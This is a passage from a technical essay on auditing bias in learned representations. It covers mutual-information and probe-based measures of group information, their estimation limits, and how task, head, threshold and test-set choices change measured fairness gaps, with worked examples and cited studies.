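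| Resampling the training data | 75.4 | 72.3 | 0.672 | 0.942 |
| Separating sex from other features | 73.1 | 70.2 | 0.659 | 0.929 |
| Domain adaptation | 74.7 | 72.5 | 0.643 | 0.918 |
| Separate classifiers for women and men | 76.5 | 76.1 | 0.578 | 0.829 |

The last method reduced the difference in precision from 3.6 points to 0.4, but its vectors still contained most of the information about sex. A score of 0.829 leaves 0.114 nats of uncertainty, so an ideal probe could identify a person's sex at least 92% of the time. The method trains a separate classifier for each sex on top of a shared representation, so nothing in the training requires the representation to remove information about sex.

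The score and distance correlation both rank the five networks in the same order as the difference in precision. An auditor with only these scores would have picked the right network, but seen a 13% improvement when the precision gap shrank by almost 90%. Five networks on one dataset are also too few to show that the rankings usually match.

### Is the score really classifier-free?

MINE learns to tell genuine pairs from mismatched ones, which is itself a classification problem. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the "classifier-based estimators".

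The connection with probes is closer than a shared use of neural networks. Suppose a probe assigns probability $q(z \mid r)$ to the person's true group. Its average loss, $-\ln q(z \mid r)$, can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains after seeing the vector, $H(Z \mid R)$. As Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, point out, this gives a lower bound on mutual information:

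$$H(Z) - \text{probe's expected loss} \;\le\; I(R;Z)$$

In the example with digits, a probe that assigns 80% probability to its prediction each time has a loss of 0.500, so the bound equals the true 0.193. An underconfident probe that assigns only 70% has a loss of 0.526, and the bound falls to 0.167. Li and Abd-Almageed wrote that measures based on a predictor's loss offer no such guarantee. That is true of the loss on training data, which a probe can reduce to zero by memorising the data. On new data, a probe's average loss gives a valid bound, apart from sampling error.

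Setting $T(r,z) = \ln \frac{q(z \mid r)}{P(z)}$ converts a probe into the function that MINE needs. The average of $e^T$ over mismatched pairs is then exactly 1, so its logarithm is 0 and MINE's bound equals the probe's. Conversely, multiplying $e^{T(r,z)}$ by $P(z)$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1 for each vector gives a probe's probabilities. The bound from this probe is never lower than the one from $T$. When the protected attribute is a set of groups, MINE therefore can't find any information that a probe of similar size would miss.

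*REPAIR* (Li and Vasconcelos, 2019) had already used the same ratio, $I/H$, to measure how far a dataset favours a given representation, with task labels in place of groups. It computed the ratio as one minus the ratio of a linear classifier's loss to the entropy of the labels. Li and Abd-Almageed included this measure among the predictor-based scores that theirs was meant to improve on.

Total variation distance is defined without a classifier, but it equals the largest possible difference between a probe's true-positive and false-positive rates. This is because the set of vectors that a probe labels "woman" is an event, and the distance is the largest difference between the groups in the probability of any event. In the example, where the distance is 0.60, the best possible accuracy with groups of equal size is $(1 + 0.60)/2 = 80\%$. The distance is also an upper bound on the demographic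 parity gap of any head that uses the vectors.

The term "classifier-free" fits distance correlation and MMD better, because computing them involves no training. They still require choosing a distance or a kernel, and that choice determines which differences they can detect in a limited sample.

### How reliable are the estimates?

Any measure built on a lower bound, whether it uses MINE or a probe, has the same weakness. A high value shows that group information is present, but a low value could mean either that there is little information or that the network failed to detect it. *FairEnc* (2026), which tries to make an image-and-text model for detecting glaucoma fairer, explains that if an encoder is trained to minimise a lower bound, the bound can collapse while the true mutual information stays the same. The paper instead considers estimators intended to give an upper bound.

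Belghazi and colleagues proved that MINE converges on the true value, given enough data and a large enough network, and gave a formula for how much data is enough. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, found an error in that proof. The second term of the bound averages exponentials, so a few very rare pairs can dominate it, yet a pair with a probability of 1 in $N$ has at least a one-in-four chance of never appearing in $N$ samples. McAllester and Stratos traced the error and found that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the range of the network's output.

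They then proved a limit for every possible estimator. If a method promises, for any data whatsoever, a lower bound that holds with 99% confidence, then the value it reports from $N$ samples will almost always be below

$$2 \ln N + 5$$

With 10,000 samples, this ceiling is about 23 nats. That makes it very hard to estimate how much information two sets of images share, which might be hundreds of nats. The ceiling hardly matters for fairness audits, because the information about a group can't exceed the group's entropy, which is at most 0.69 nats for two sexes and 2.9 nats for 18 combinations of age and sex.

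*CCMI* (2019) reports that MINE's result also depends heavily on network size, batch size and learning rate. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) reports that researchers had mostly tested neural estimators with an endless supply of fresh data, which hides overfitting, and had no accepted way to tell when an estimate had failed. MINE can also overestimate mutual information when it computes its averages from samples, so in practice it is not a strict lower bound.

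Abdelaleem and colleagues propose stopping training early, repeating the estimate on smaller subsets to check whether it changes, and reporting a confidence interval. With these checks, they got reliable estimates for 500-dimensional data from as few as 256 samples, provided that a small number of hidden factors explained the dependence. When Foresti and colleagues compared older statistical estimators, MINE-type estimators and newer ones based on diffusion models, each type performed best on some tests.

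### Information that is hard to extract

Mutual information doesn't measure how easily the information can be used, even when it is estimated perfectly. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, each either 1 or −1 with equal probability, which match for every man and differ for every woman. The representation reveals sex completely, so the mutual information is 0.693 nats, but a linear probe can do no better than guess because neither number alone carries any information about sex. If the encoder also outputs the product of the two numbers, a linear probe can predict sex perfectly, but the mutual information stays the same.

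Reversible transformations preserve mutual information, so an encoder that loses nothing has exactly as much group information as the original photographs or biographies, however hard that information is to extract. More generally, no processing can increase mutual information, so a deeper layer can never have more of it than an earlier one. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of an encrypted message in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. The message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, but it is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it.

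Probe accuracy has the opposite problem, since a powerful probe can learn so much of the task itself that its success is weak evidence of what the vectors encode. Researchers who study what language encoders learn have developed several remedies, mostly for probes of grammar, and the same methods work when the label is a protected attribute.

#### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language encoder. As a control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same probes to predict these tags. A probe can learn the random tags only by memorising words. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

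| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes barely differ in accuracy on real tags, but the large network predicts random tags nearly as well as real ones. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such networks, didn't reliably improve selectivity. Selectivity can also rank representations differently than accuracy does. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

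In this control, a probe can reach high accuracy on new sentences because most of their words also occurred in training. In the CelebA experiment, by contrast, the mispaired labels should have left no pattern that would apply to new examples. An equivalent control for faces would give each person a random label and keep it across all of that person's photographs. A probe that did well on new photographs of the same people would then be recognising individuals.

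*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags make the control unlike real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same tag, so the ideal model only memorises each word's tag. Selectivity is still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, presents it as the check on probe accuracy.

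*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) also shows how to run a shuffled control properly. The researchers trained probes to separate successful from failed internal states of two language models. For the controls, they shuffled the labels among states at the same position in the model's reasoning, trained probes on the shuffled labels, and tested them on held-out data in the same way as the real probes. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random successful state above a random failed one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On average, the real probes scored 0.28 higher than the controls for one model and 0.26 higher for the other.

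#### Description length

Voita and Titov measure the effort a probe needs as well as its final accuracy. They imagine that Alice knows everyone's labels and wants to send them to Bob, who has only the vectors. If a probe predicts the labels well, Alice can send them in a short code, but she also has to tell Bob what the probe is. The description length is the total number of bits she sends.

The online code is the version that is easier to run. Alice first sends a small portion of the labels without using a probe. She and Bob then both train a probe on that portion and use it to encode the next, larger one, repeating this until Bob has all the labels. If the vectors have a clear pattern, the probe learns it early and the rest of the message is short.

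On ELMo's first layer, a large probe's accuracy looked similar on real parts of speech (97.5%) and random tags (91.9%), but the description lengths were 85 and 470 kilobits. On the layer below, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but the real tags still had the shorter description (163 kilobits against 267). The online code led to the same conclusions and has the practical advantage that auditors can run it with an ordinary probe.

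#### Usable information

Xu and colleagues changed the definition of information itself. They first fix a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that someone is able to use, such as all linear classifiers. Usable information is then the drop in the best loss that any predictor in the set can achieve:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Z) = \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln f(z)\right] - \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln f(z \mid r)\right]$$

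The first term is the best loss without the vector, and the second is the best loss with it. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information. In the example with two numbers, the result is zero for linear predictors and 0.693 nats for a small neural network. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear encoding can hold a lot of information, little of which is usable.

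With this definition, a linear probe's loss on new data estimates a quantity of interest, rather than giving a possibly loose bound on a different one. The measure in Li and Vasconcelos is also better understood this way, since a linear classifier often can't express the true probabilities. Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues proved that for simple sets of predictors, such as linear ones with bounded weights, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

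The measured amount of information depends on $\mathcal{V}$, the set of predictors allowed to extract it. Researchers trained representations to hide a protected attribute from one type of predictor, then tried to recover the attribute with another, on three datasets common in fairness research. Types of predictor that had not been used in training usually recovered more information about the attribute. In one case, the representation had been trained against a predictor that compares each person with similar people. A two-layer neural network could still rank people by the protected attribute with a score of 0.857, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

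A firm that has already decided on a linear head could reasonably measure only linear information, but a company that sells vectors to unknown customers has to try several types of probe, including strong ones. Researchers don't always try several types. *MUtE* (2026), a method for erasing a concept from representations, uses small neural networks of one standard type as probes and averages the results over five runs. Averaging reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't show what a different type of probe would find.

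## How much does a task-based audit depend on the task and data chosen?

An auditor who measures group information must choose a type of probe. Measuring bias through a downstream task involves more choices: the label, the head, the threshold, the test set and the gap to report. Any of these choices can change the result for an encoder, in the worst case from no gap to the largest possible gap.

### The steps of an audit

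Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, audited encoders for chest X-rays in a fairly typical way:

1. **Freeze the encoder.** They took three existing encoders and left their weights unchanged. Each encoder turned an X-ray into a vector of 512 or 768 numbers.
2. **Choose the labels.** One of their datasets, CheXpert, has 14 labels per image, including "No Finding" for a healthy chest. They sampled 15,000 patients and assigned 10,500 to training, 1,500 to validation and 3,000 to testing. Splitting by patient kept each person's images out of more than one set.
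3. **Train a head.** They used either a linear classifier or a small neural network.
4. **Pick a threshold.** A head outputs a score, which becomes a decision only once someone sets a cut-off. For each label, they chose the cut-off that gave the largest difference between true-positive and false-positive rates on the validation patients.
5. **Compute the gaps.** They compared groups by sex, race and age on the test patients, using the largest group as the reference. Their main measure was underdiagnosis, the share of X-rays with a finding that the head labelled "No Finding".
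6. **Estimate the uncertainty.** They redrew the test patients at random 500 times and recorded how much the gaps moved. They redrew whole patients because the dataset has about three images per person, and images of one person are not independent evidence.

### How precise is a measured gap?

The true-positive-rate gap depends only on people who are truly positive, and a test set may contain few of them. If the two groups have true-positive rates $t_1$ and $t_2$ and $n_1$ and $n_2$ positive cases, the 95% confidence interval extends on either side of the measured gap by about

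$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{t_1(1-t_1)}{n_1} + \frac{t_2(1-t_2)}{n_2}}$$

If two groups have true positive rates near 0.8, and the test data include 200 positive cases from one group and 50 from the other, the 95% margin of error for the gap between their rates is about 0.12. A measured gap of 0.10 would then be compatible with no gap or with one of 0.22. Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group, so even unlimited cases from the larger group would only reduce the margin to 0.11. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 1,230 positive cases from the larger group and 310 from the smaller.

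The recruiting firm estimated its gap of 0.20 from 60 qualified men and 40 qualified women. With so few people, the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.38, which is some evidence of a gap but leaves its size very uncertain.

Auditors often flag any gap above a fixed limit. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) object that this treats a group of 10 people like a group of 10,000. They derive a confidence interval for the demographic parity gap, show that the same approach works for other measures, and calculate the smallest group for which a verdict is possible. If a classifier rejects 30% of people overall, a group of ten needs at least six rejections to provide evidence of a disadvantage at the 5% level. If it rejects 90% overall, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected. The usual formula is unreliable for small groups, so they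 switch to a Bayesian estimate when either outcome occurs fewer than 30 times in the group or in the rest of the population.

These intervals describe one trained model, but retraining can also change the gap. In *FAIRSPLIT*, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict income from census records, using five random seeds for each method. With ordinary training, the demographic parity gap between women and men averaged 19.4 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Training the classifier against an adversary that predicts a person's sex reduced the average to 6.1 points, but the standard deviation was 5.7. A small gap in one run of that method would therefore be weak evidence of a small gap in another.

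### One encoder, two verdicts

More data cannot remove the dependence on the task. Suppose a representation consists of two bits, $r = (Y, S)$, where $Y$ is the label for some task and $S$ is the person's group, A or B. A classifier head that predicts $Y$ can output the first bit and make no errors. Its true-positive rate is then 1 and its false-positive rate is 0 in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds.

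Now another firm uses the same representation to predict a different label, $Y'$. This label is independent of $Y$ within each group, and it is positive for 60% of group A and 40% of group B. The first bit is useless for this task, and the second reveals only which group a person belongs to. The most accurate head therefore accepts everyone in group A and no one in group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
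|---|---|---|
| Share with a positive label $Y'$ | 60% | 40% |
| Share accepted | 100% | 0% |
| True-positive rate | 1 | 0 |
| False-positive rate | 1 | 0 |

The encoder is the same, but every gap is now as large as it can be. The head is right 60% of the time in each group. If the groups are the same size and $Y$ is equally common in both, a head that doesn't use the group can be right at most 50% of the time, so ordinary training would favour the discriminatory head.

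A firm might refuse to use a head that is only 60% accurate. The example also depends on the representation containing no other evidence about $Y'$. If it had a third bit that matched $Y'$ for 80% of people with each value of $Y'$ in both groups, the most accurate head would follow that bit and ignore the group, because the bit is strong enough evidence to outweigh the difference between 60% and 40%. The head would then satisfy equalized odds, with a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.2 in both groups. The danger is greatest when an encoder retains a person's group but little information relevant to the new task.

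### Different tasks, different groups

In *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026) tested eight speech encoders on two tasks, transcribing speech and identifying the speaker. They froze each encoder and trained linear heads on every layer to do these tasks. One of their test sets had 1,038 speakers, with information on age, gender, dialect and native language. They measured bias by how far each group's error rate was from the overall rate.

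For speaker identification, the early layers had the fewest errors and the least bias. For transcription, later layers had fewer errors but more bias, and the layers with the fewest errors had close to the most bias. An auditor looking for the fairest layer would therefore choose differently for each task.

The disadvantaged groups also differed by task. Children did worse on both, but non-native speakers did worse mainly on transcription and women mainly on speaker identification. An audit of transcription alone would have found almost no difference between women and men.

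Part of the layer pattern may be due to overall error rates. The gap between groups can only be small when a head gets nearly every word wrong for everyone, as in the earliest layers, or nearly every word right. That would not explain why different groups do worse.

Herron and colleagues also trained the encoders further on transcription, once with an ordinary method and once with one intended to make them fairer. Both methods reduced errors overall but barely changed the bias. The researchers concluded that the bias originates in the encoders, since a single linear layer has little capacity to learn bias of its own. They acknowledge that a more powerful head than this layer might correct some of the bias.

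Even closely related tasks can give different results. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) used one frozen encoder with three types of head to predict eight labels from chest X-rays. The most complex head, which combined information from several layers and had about 38 million parameters, was the most accurate on all eight labels but didn't consistently reduce the differences between groups. Compared with a linear head, it reduced racial differences for lung lesions but consistently increased them for pneumonia. Differences for fluid around the lung and for collapsed lung hardly depended on the head.

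For one condition, consolidation, varying which layers the complex head used barely affected overall performance but noticeably changed the differences between groups. The study covers one encoder and one dataset, so its findings for particular diagnoses may not hold elsewhere. But it shows that an auditor can't infer the gap between groups for one diagnosis from the gap for another, or from overall accuracy.

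### When the audit task is also the training task

Researchers who train representations to be fair usually need a label during training to keep them useful, and many then evaluate the result on that same label. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* calls predicting this label the proxy task, and argues that evaluating on it favors representations that contain almost no other information.

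For any representation $r$ and a head $h$ trained on it for the proxy task, replacing $r$ with the head's prediction $h(r)$, a single bit, leaves the accuracy and the demographic parity gap unchanged, so the evaluation scores both the same. By its standards, the bit is even preferable, because a later head can only copy it, reverse it, always accept or always reject, which makes the worst possible gap easy to calculate. But the bit would be nearly worthless to a company whose teams need the data for other purposes.

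To test how much this matters in practice, the researchers defined four additional tasks for each of two datasets. One dataset covers 183,896 Californians from census data, with sex as the protected attribute and income above $50,000 as the proxy task. Agreement between the additional labels and the proxy label ranges from 55% of people for a label about weeks worked to 86% for one about earnings. The other dataset contains 218,415 health records, with age above or below 60 as the protected attribute.

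The experiments used five published methods to train representations with only the proxy label, then trained a new head for each task. All five methods did reasonably well on tasks similar to the proxy and worse on unrelated ones. On the health data, some of the supposedly fair representations led to larger demographic parity gaps than a classifier trained on the raw data without regard to fairness. The two-bit example suggests this may have happened because training discarded evidence relevant to the new task but left traces of the group.

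The unrelated tasks were not inherently harder, since one method reached a reasonable balance of accuracy and fairness on every new label when trained on it directly. The researchers also trained representations to reconstruct the original data instead of predicting the proxy label. For the method that did best on the proxy tasks, this improved results on unrelated tasks but worsened them on similar ones.

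How much the task matters also depends on the dataset. For classifiers trained on the raw health records, the demographic parity gap ranged from 0.17 to 0.39 depending on the label. On the census data, it stayed between 0.05 and 0.07 for all five labels. However, the benchmark was limited to tasks with gaps between 0.05 and 0.5, so it leaves out labels with almost no gap or a very large one.

#### A case where fairness transferred

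Shkabrii and colleagues report a more encouraging result with FairSplit, which divides a representation's coordinates into two parts. It trains one part to be as independent of the group as possible and lets the other encode the group information. The head receives only the first part.

They took vectors for celebrity photographs from three frozen image encoders and trained a small network on top of each, with high cheekbones as the label and sex as the protected attribute. They then froze that network too and trained a new linear head to predict whether the person was young. The new head's training used no information about sex. These are the gaps for one of the encoders, CLIP ResNet-50, in percentage points:

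| Task | Training | Demographic parity gap | True-positive-rate gap | False-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High cheekbones | Ordinary | 27.1 | 14.0 | 1.7 |
| High cheekbones | FairSplit | 15.4 | 1.5 | 9.4 |
| Young | Ordinary | 23.4 | 6.1 | 23.3 |
| Young | FairSplit | 12.2 | 0.9 | 7.6 |

The improvement carried over to the new task on all three encoders, and average precision stayed at 95% or more of its original level. But this is only one pair of tasks, which the researchers describe as related. With one of the encoders, a non-linear probe could still identify a person's sex with 97% accuracy from the part of its output that was supposed to be independent of sex, so a different head for another task might still use that information.

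The table also shows that which task is more biased may depend on the measure used. With ordinary training, the cheekbone task has larger gaps in positive predictions and true-positive rates, but the age task has a far larger gap in false-positive rates. FairSplit even increased the false-positive-rate gap on the task it was trained for.

### The head and the threshold

Heads, like probes, differ in how much group information they can use. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared a linear head, logistic regression, with two methods that combine many decision trees. A data preparation method that removed only linear correlation with the protected attribute worked best with the linear head. When Shkabrii and colleagues trained FairSplit to predict whether annotators had called a face attractive, the demographic parity gap was 23.1 points with a non-linear head and 18.3 with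 a linear one. With ordinary training, the type of head made little difference (53.7 against 52.8).

The choice of threshold can matter even more. In the two-bit example, a well-trained head for $Y'$ gives everyone in group A a score of 0.6 and everyone in group B a score of 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 accepts everyone in group A and no one in group B, while a threshold of 0.35 accepts everyone and makes all the gaps zero.

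The census income data showed a similar pattern. FairSplit's demographic parity gap was 1.0 point at the usual threshold of 0.5 but 19.8 points at the worst possible threshold, slightly more than the 19.4 points for ordinary training at 0.5. According to the researchers, most scores were clustered in a narrow range below 0.5, where a small difference in scores can move many people across a threshold. A lender that lowered the threshold into that range to approve more people could introduce a large gap without retraining the model.

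Some audits use a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. Gupta and colleagues used the chance that a head ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. This makes diagnoses easier to compare, but a hospital that acts on the head's output still has to choose a threshold.

### Labels that are already biased

The true-positive-rate gap is calculated as if the recorded labels were correct. Shkabrii and colleagues note that a model can be accurate but unfair if it perfectly reproduces labels shaped by past bias.

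Suppose the managers who labelled the recruiting firm's 100 women and 100 men recognised all 60 qualified men but only 30 of the 40 qualified women. A head that reproduces their labels exactly has a measured true-positive rate of 1 for both sexes and satisfies equalized odds, but it actually accepts 75% of qualified women and 100% of qualified men. More test data labelled by the same managers would not reveal this gap, because it would contain the same kind of mistake.

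The demographic parity gap doesn't depend on labels, and here it would be 30 points. But a perfectly correct head would have a gap of 20 points, so the auditor would still need to know the true share of qualified women to tell the two situations apart.

Labels for medical images often come from doctors' reports, which a program converts into a list of conditions. Some entries are uncertain. Gupta and colleagues counted these as negative, while Askari and Golnari excluded them. If doctors express uncertainty more often about one group of patients, the two rules could produce different gaps between groups from the same X-rays.

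### Who is in the test set

In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) tested how much a result can change when only the mix of people in the test set changes. They trained a classifier to predict occupations from the *Bias in Bios* biographies and evaluated it on three versions of the test set. One was the original, in which over 90% of the nurses are women. The other two had equal numbers of women and men in every occupation. The researchers balanced one by repeating biographies of the less common sex (oversampling) and the other by removing some biographies of the more common sex (subsampling).

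For several measures, they calculated the gap between women and men in each occupation, then correlated these gaps with women's share of each occupation in the training data. They also used three overall measures: independence, which corresponds to demographic parity; separation, which corresponds to equalized odds; and sufficiency, which measures whether a given prediction is equally likely to be right for both sexes.

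| Measure | Original | Oversampled | Subsampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation for true-positive-rate gaps | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Correlation for precision gaps | 0.71 | −0.80 | −0.89 |
| Independence | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Separation | 2.27 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Sufficiency | 1.94 | 0.74 | 9.15 |

The true-positive-rate result is stable, but the precision result reverses. Precision is the share of people predicted to have an occupation who really have it, so it depends on how common the occupation is in each group.

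An invented example shows how changing the test set can reverse the sign of a precision gap. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of female nurses and 60% of male nurses, and wrongly labels 5% of other women and 1% of other men as nurses. The test set has 100 female nurses, 10 male nurses, and 900 people of each sex who aren't nurses. For women, the classifier makes 90 correct and 45 wrong predictions of "nurse", a precision of 67%. For men, it makes 6 correct and 9 wrong ones, a precision of 40%. If the auditor then removes 90 of the female nurses to balance the occupation, the classifier makes only 9 correct predictions for women and still makes 45 wrong ones, so their precision falls to 17%. Precision is now higher for men, although the classifier hasn't changed and the true-positive-rate gap is still 30 points.

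Separation compares people who have the same occupation, but balancing can still affect it here. Orgad and Belinkov compared each sex with both sexes combined, and balancing changes the combined group. That could explain at least part of the drop.

Demographic parity is especially sensitive to the mix of people in the data. Shkabrii and colleagues resampled celebrity photographs to vary the difference in smiling rates between the sexes, keeping the encoder, the task and the overall share of smiling people the same. An ordinary classifier's demographic parity gap was 4.0 percentage points when the smiling rates differed by 5 points, and 45.7 when they differed by 45. Average precision was about 98% throughout. An accurate classifier reproduces the difference in the data, so the gap can reflect the sample more than the encoder.

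Orgad and Belinkov recommend balanced test sets for measuring a model's bias. Balanced sets are suitable for comparing models, but a recruiter looking for nurses faces a pool that is mostly women, so the original test set better reflects the errors that recruiter will see. Balancing by subsampling also discards data, while oversampling only repeats people already in the set, so an auditor who counts the copies as new cases will report a confidence interval that is too narrow.

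### Which gap to report

Reducing one gap can increase another. In the census income experiments, Shkabrii and colleagues also tested a rival method, DRAlign, which cut the demographic parity gap from 19.4 points to 0.7 but raised the true-positive-rate gap from 9.3 to 34.2. In this dataset, the share of men with high incomes is about 20 points higher than the share of women with high incomes. A classifier that predicts high income at the same rate for both groups must therefore miss more high-earning men or include more women with lower incomes. The researchers also selected each method's settings to minimise the demographic parity gap, which favoured settings that reduced that gap even if they increased the other.

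Czarnowska and colleagues found a similar conflict between error rates when they tested sentiment classifiers on sentences that mentioned different groups. For sentences about cisgender people, a measure based on false negatives showed pronounced bias, while one based on false positives showed none, because the classifier treated the group differently only in positive sentences. Which error matters more depends on the use. They point out that misclassifying positive sentences about a group as negative can reinforce stereotypes, whereas a false positive can do more damage when a court decides whether to convict someone of a minor crime.

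An audit's result also depends on how the auditor combines the numbers. False-negative rates of 0.2% and 0.6% differ by a factor of three, and rates of 40% and 60% by a factor of only 1.5, but the second difference affects far more people. Czarnowska and colleagues therefore consider ratios misleading unless the auditor also reports the original rates.

They also found that an influential pair of measures adds up every group's difference from the overall rate without dividing by the number of groups. If each group differs by 0.02, the total is 0.04 for two groups and 0.14 for seven. Dividing by the number of groups fixes this but can hide a problem that affects only one group. If one group in seven differs by 0.14 and the others don't differ at all, the average is 0.02, the same as if all seven differed by 0.02.

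## Does low group information guarantee fair decisions?

A task-based audit covers one label, one head and one population at a time. A limit on group information could cover every head, including heads that nobody has trained yet, because a head can't separate two groups whose vectors look the same. This reasoning is sound for demographic parity, though even that guarantee fails if the population changes enough. Low group information doesn't guarantee similar error rates.

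### A limit on every head's demographic parity gap

Let $d$ be the total variation distance between men's and women's vectors, and let $A$ be the set of vectors that a head accepts. A person gets a positive decision exactly when their vector is in $A$, so

$$\left|P(\hat{y}=1 \mid \text{man}) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid \text{woman})\right| = \left|P(r \in A \mid \text{man}) - P(r \in A \mid \text{woman})\right| \le d$$

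The middle expression is the difference in the probability of one event, and $d$ is the largest such difference over all events. Some heads are partly random, for example accepting a certain vector 70% of the time. Using such a head is equivalent to choosing among fixed heads at random, so its gap can't exceed $d$ either.

The proof doesn't use the true label or assume anything about how the head works, so it holds for every task and every head that sees only the vectors, even one built to discriminate. Zhao and Gordon (2019) derived the same limit in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* from the general rule that processing data cannot make two groups easier to tell apart.

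No bound smaller than $d$ would hold for every head, because a head that accepts exactly the vectors that are more common among men than among women has a gap of $d$. When the groups are of equal size, this head is also the most accurate possible probe, so if no probe can exceed 55% accuracy, no head can have a gap above 0.10.

### How small is small enough?

Suppose a representation is a single bit that is 1 for 60% of one group and 40% of another group of the same size. The mutual information between the bit and the group is 0.020 nats, or 0.029 on Li and Abd-Almageed's normalised scale. The best debiased face network in their comparison scored 0.829, so an auditor might consider 0.029 close to perfect.

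A head that copies the bit nevertheless accepts 60% of one group and 40% of the other, a gap of 0.2. The lower rate is 67% of the higher one, so the head also fails the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate counts as evidence of discrimination.

Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, proved that mutual information does limit the demographic parity gap of any head. Earlier work had relied on the rule that processing can't increase information, which by itself says nothing about the size of the gap. For two groups of equal size, a gap of $\Delta$ requires at least this much information:

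$$I(R;Z) \ge \ln 2 - H\!\left(\tfrac{1+\Delta}{2}\right) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^2$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy of a split into shares $p$ and $1-p$. The information grows with the square of the gap, so halving the permitted gap means cutting the information to about a quarter:

| Largest permitted gap | Mutual information (nats) | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.131 | 0.189 |
| 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.029 |
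| 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The normalised score also depends on group sizes. If the group with the lower rate made up only 1% of the population, the same bit would score 0.014, half as much, although the gap would still be 0.2. Total variation distance doesn't have this problem, because it compares the groups without weighting them by size.

A small total variation distance $d$ doesn't guarantee that a head passes the four-fifths rule, because the rule concerns the ratio of the groups' acceptance rates. If the more successful group's acceptance rate is $q$, the other group's rate is at least $q - d$, so the ratio is at least $1 - d/q$. To guarantee a ratio of at least 0.8, $d$ can't exceed $0.2q$. An employer that accepts 5% of applicants from the more successful group would need $d$ to be 0.01 or less, so the best probe could be right at most 50.5% of the time on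 balanced data.

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) introduced testing data for this kind of discrimination by trying to predict the protected attribute. It proved that anyone can turn a decision rule that fails the four-fifths rule into a predictor of the attribute. But *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) points out that the predictor may be barely better than guessing if the decision rule accepts almost no one. An auditor therefore needs to know roughly how many people the head will accept, which depends on the task.

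### Zero group information and a misjudged minority

Suppose that 90% of people belong to a majority and 10% to a minority, and that half of each group is truly positive. An encoder produces one bit, which equals the true label for the majority and its opposite for the minority. A head that copies the bit gives these results:

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Share accepted | 50% | 50% |
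| True-positive rate | 1 | 0 |
| False-positive rate | 0 | 1 |

The bit is 1 for half of each group, so it contains no group information. Its mutual information with the group and the total variation distance are both zero, and even the best probe does no better than guessing. The head is right 90% of the time, the highest accuracy possible with this bit, but it is wrong about every member of the minority.

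A person's group can be identified only by someone who also knows the true label. Among people with a positive label, a 1 always means the majority and a 0 the minority. An auditor could find the problem by measuring group information separately for people with positive and negative labels, but this requires choosing a label, which makes the measure task-based.

An encoder is much more likely to work less well for a minority, perhaps because it learned from fewer examples of that group, than to produce a feature that means exactly the opposite in two groups. If the bit matches the label for 95% of the majority and 70% of the minority, it is still 1 for half of each group. A head that copies the bit then has a true-positive-rate gap of 0.25, even though the bit again contains no group information.

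Zhao and Gordon proved a result about when similar representations do lead to similar error rates:

$$|\text{err}_0 - \text{err}_1| \le (n_0 + n_1) + d + D$$

The left-hand side is the difference between the head's error rates in the two groups. On the right, $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the error rates of the best possible rule for each group, and $D$ is how often those two rules disagree. Low group information makes only $d$ small. In the extreme example, the best rule for the majority copies the bit and the best rule for the minority reverses it, so $D$ is 1 and the limit is useless. In the milder example, both groups have the same best rule, but $n_0 + n_1$ is 0.05 + 0.30, so the error rates could differ by up to 0.35, and they actually differ by 0.25.

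An auditor needs task labels from both groups to estimate $n_0$, $n_1$ and $D$. With those labels, the auditor could train a head and measure the difference directly.

### Tasks that the representation predicts well

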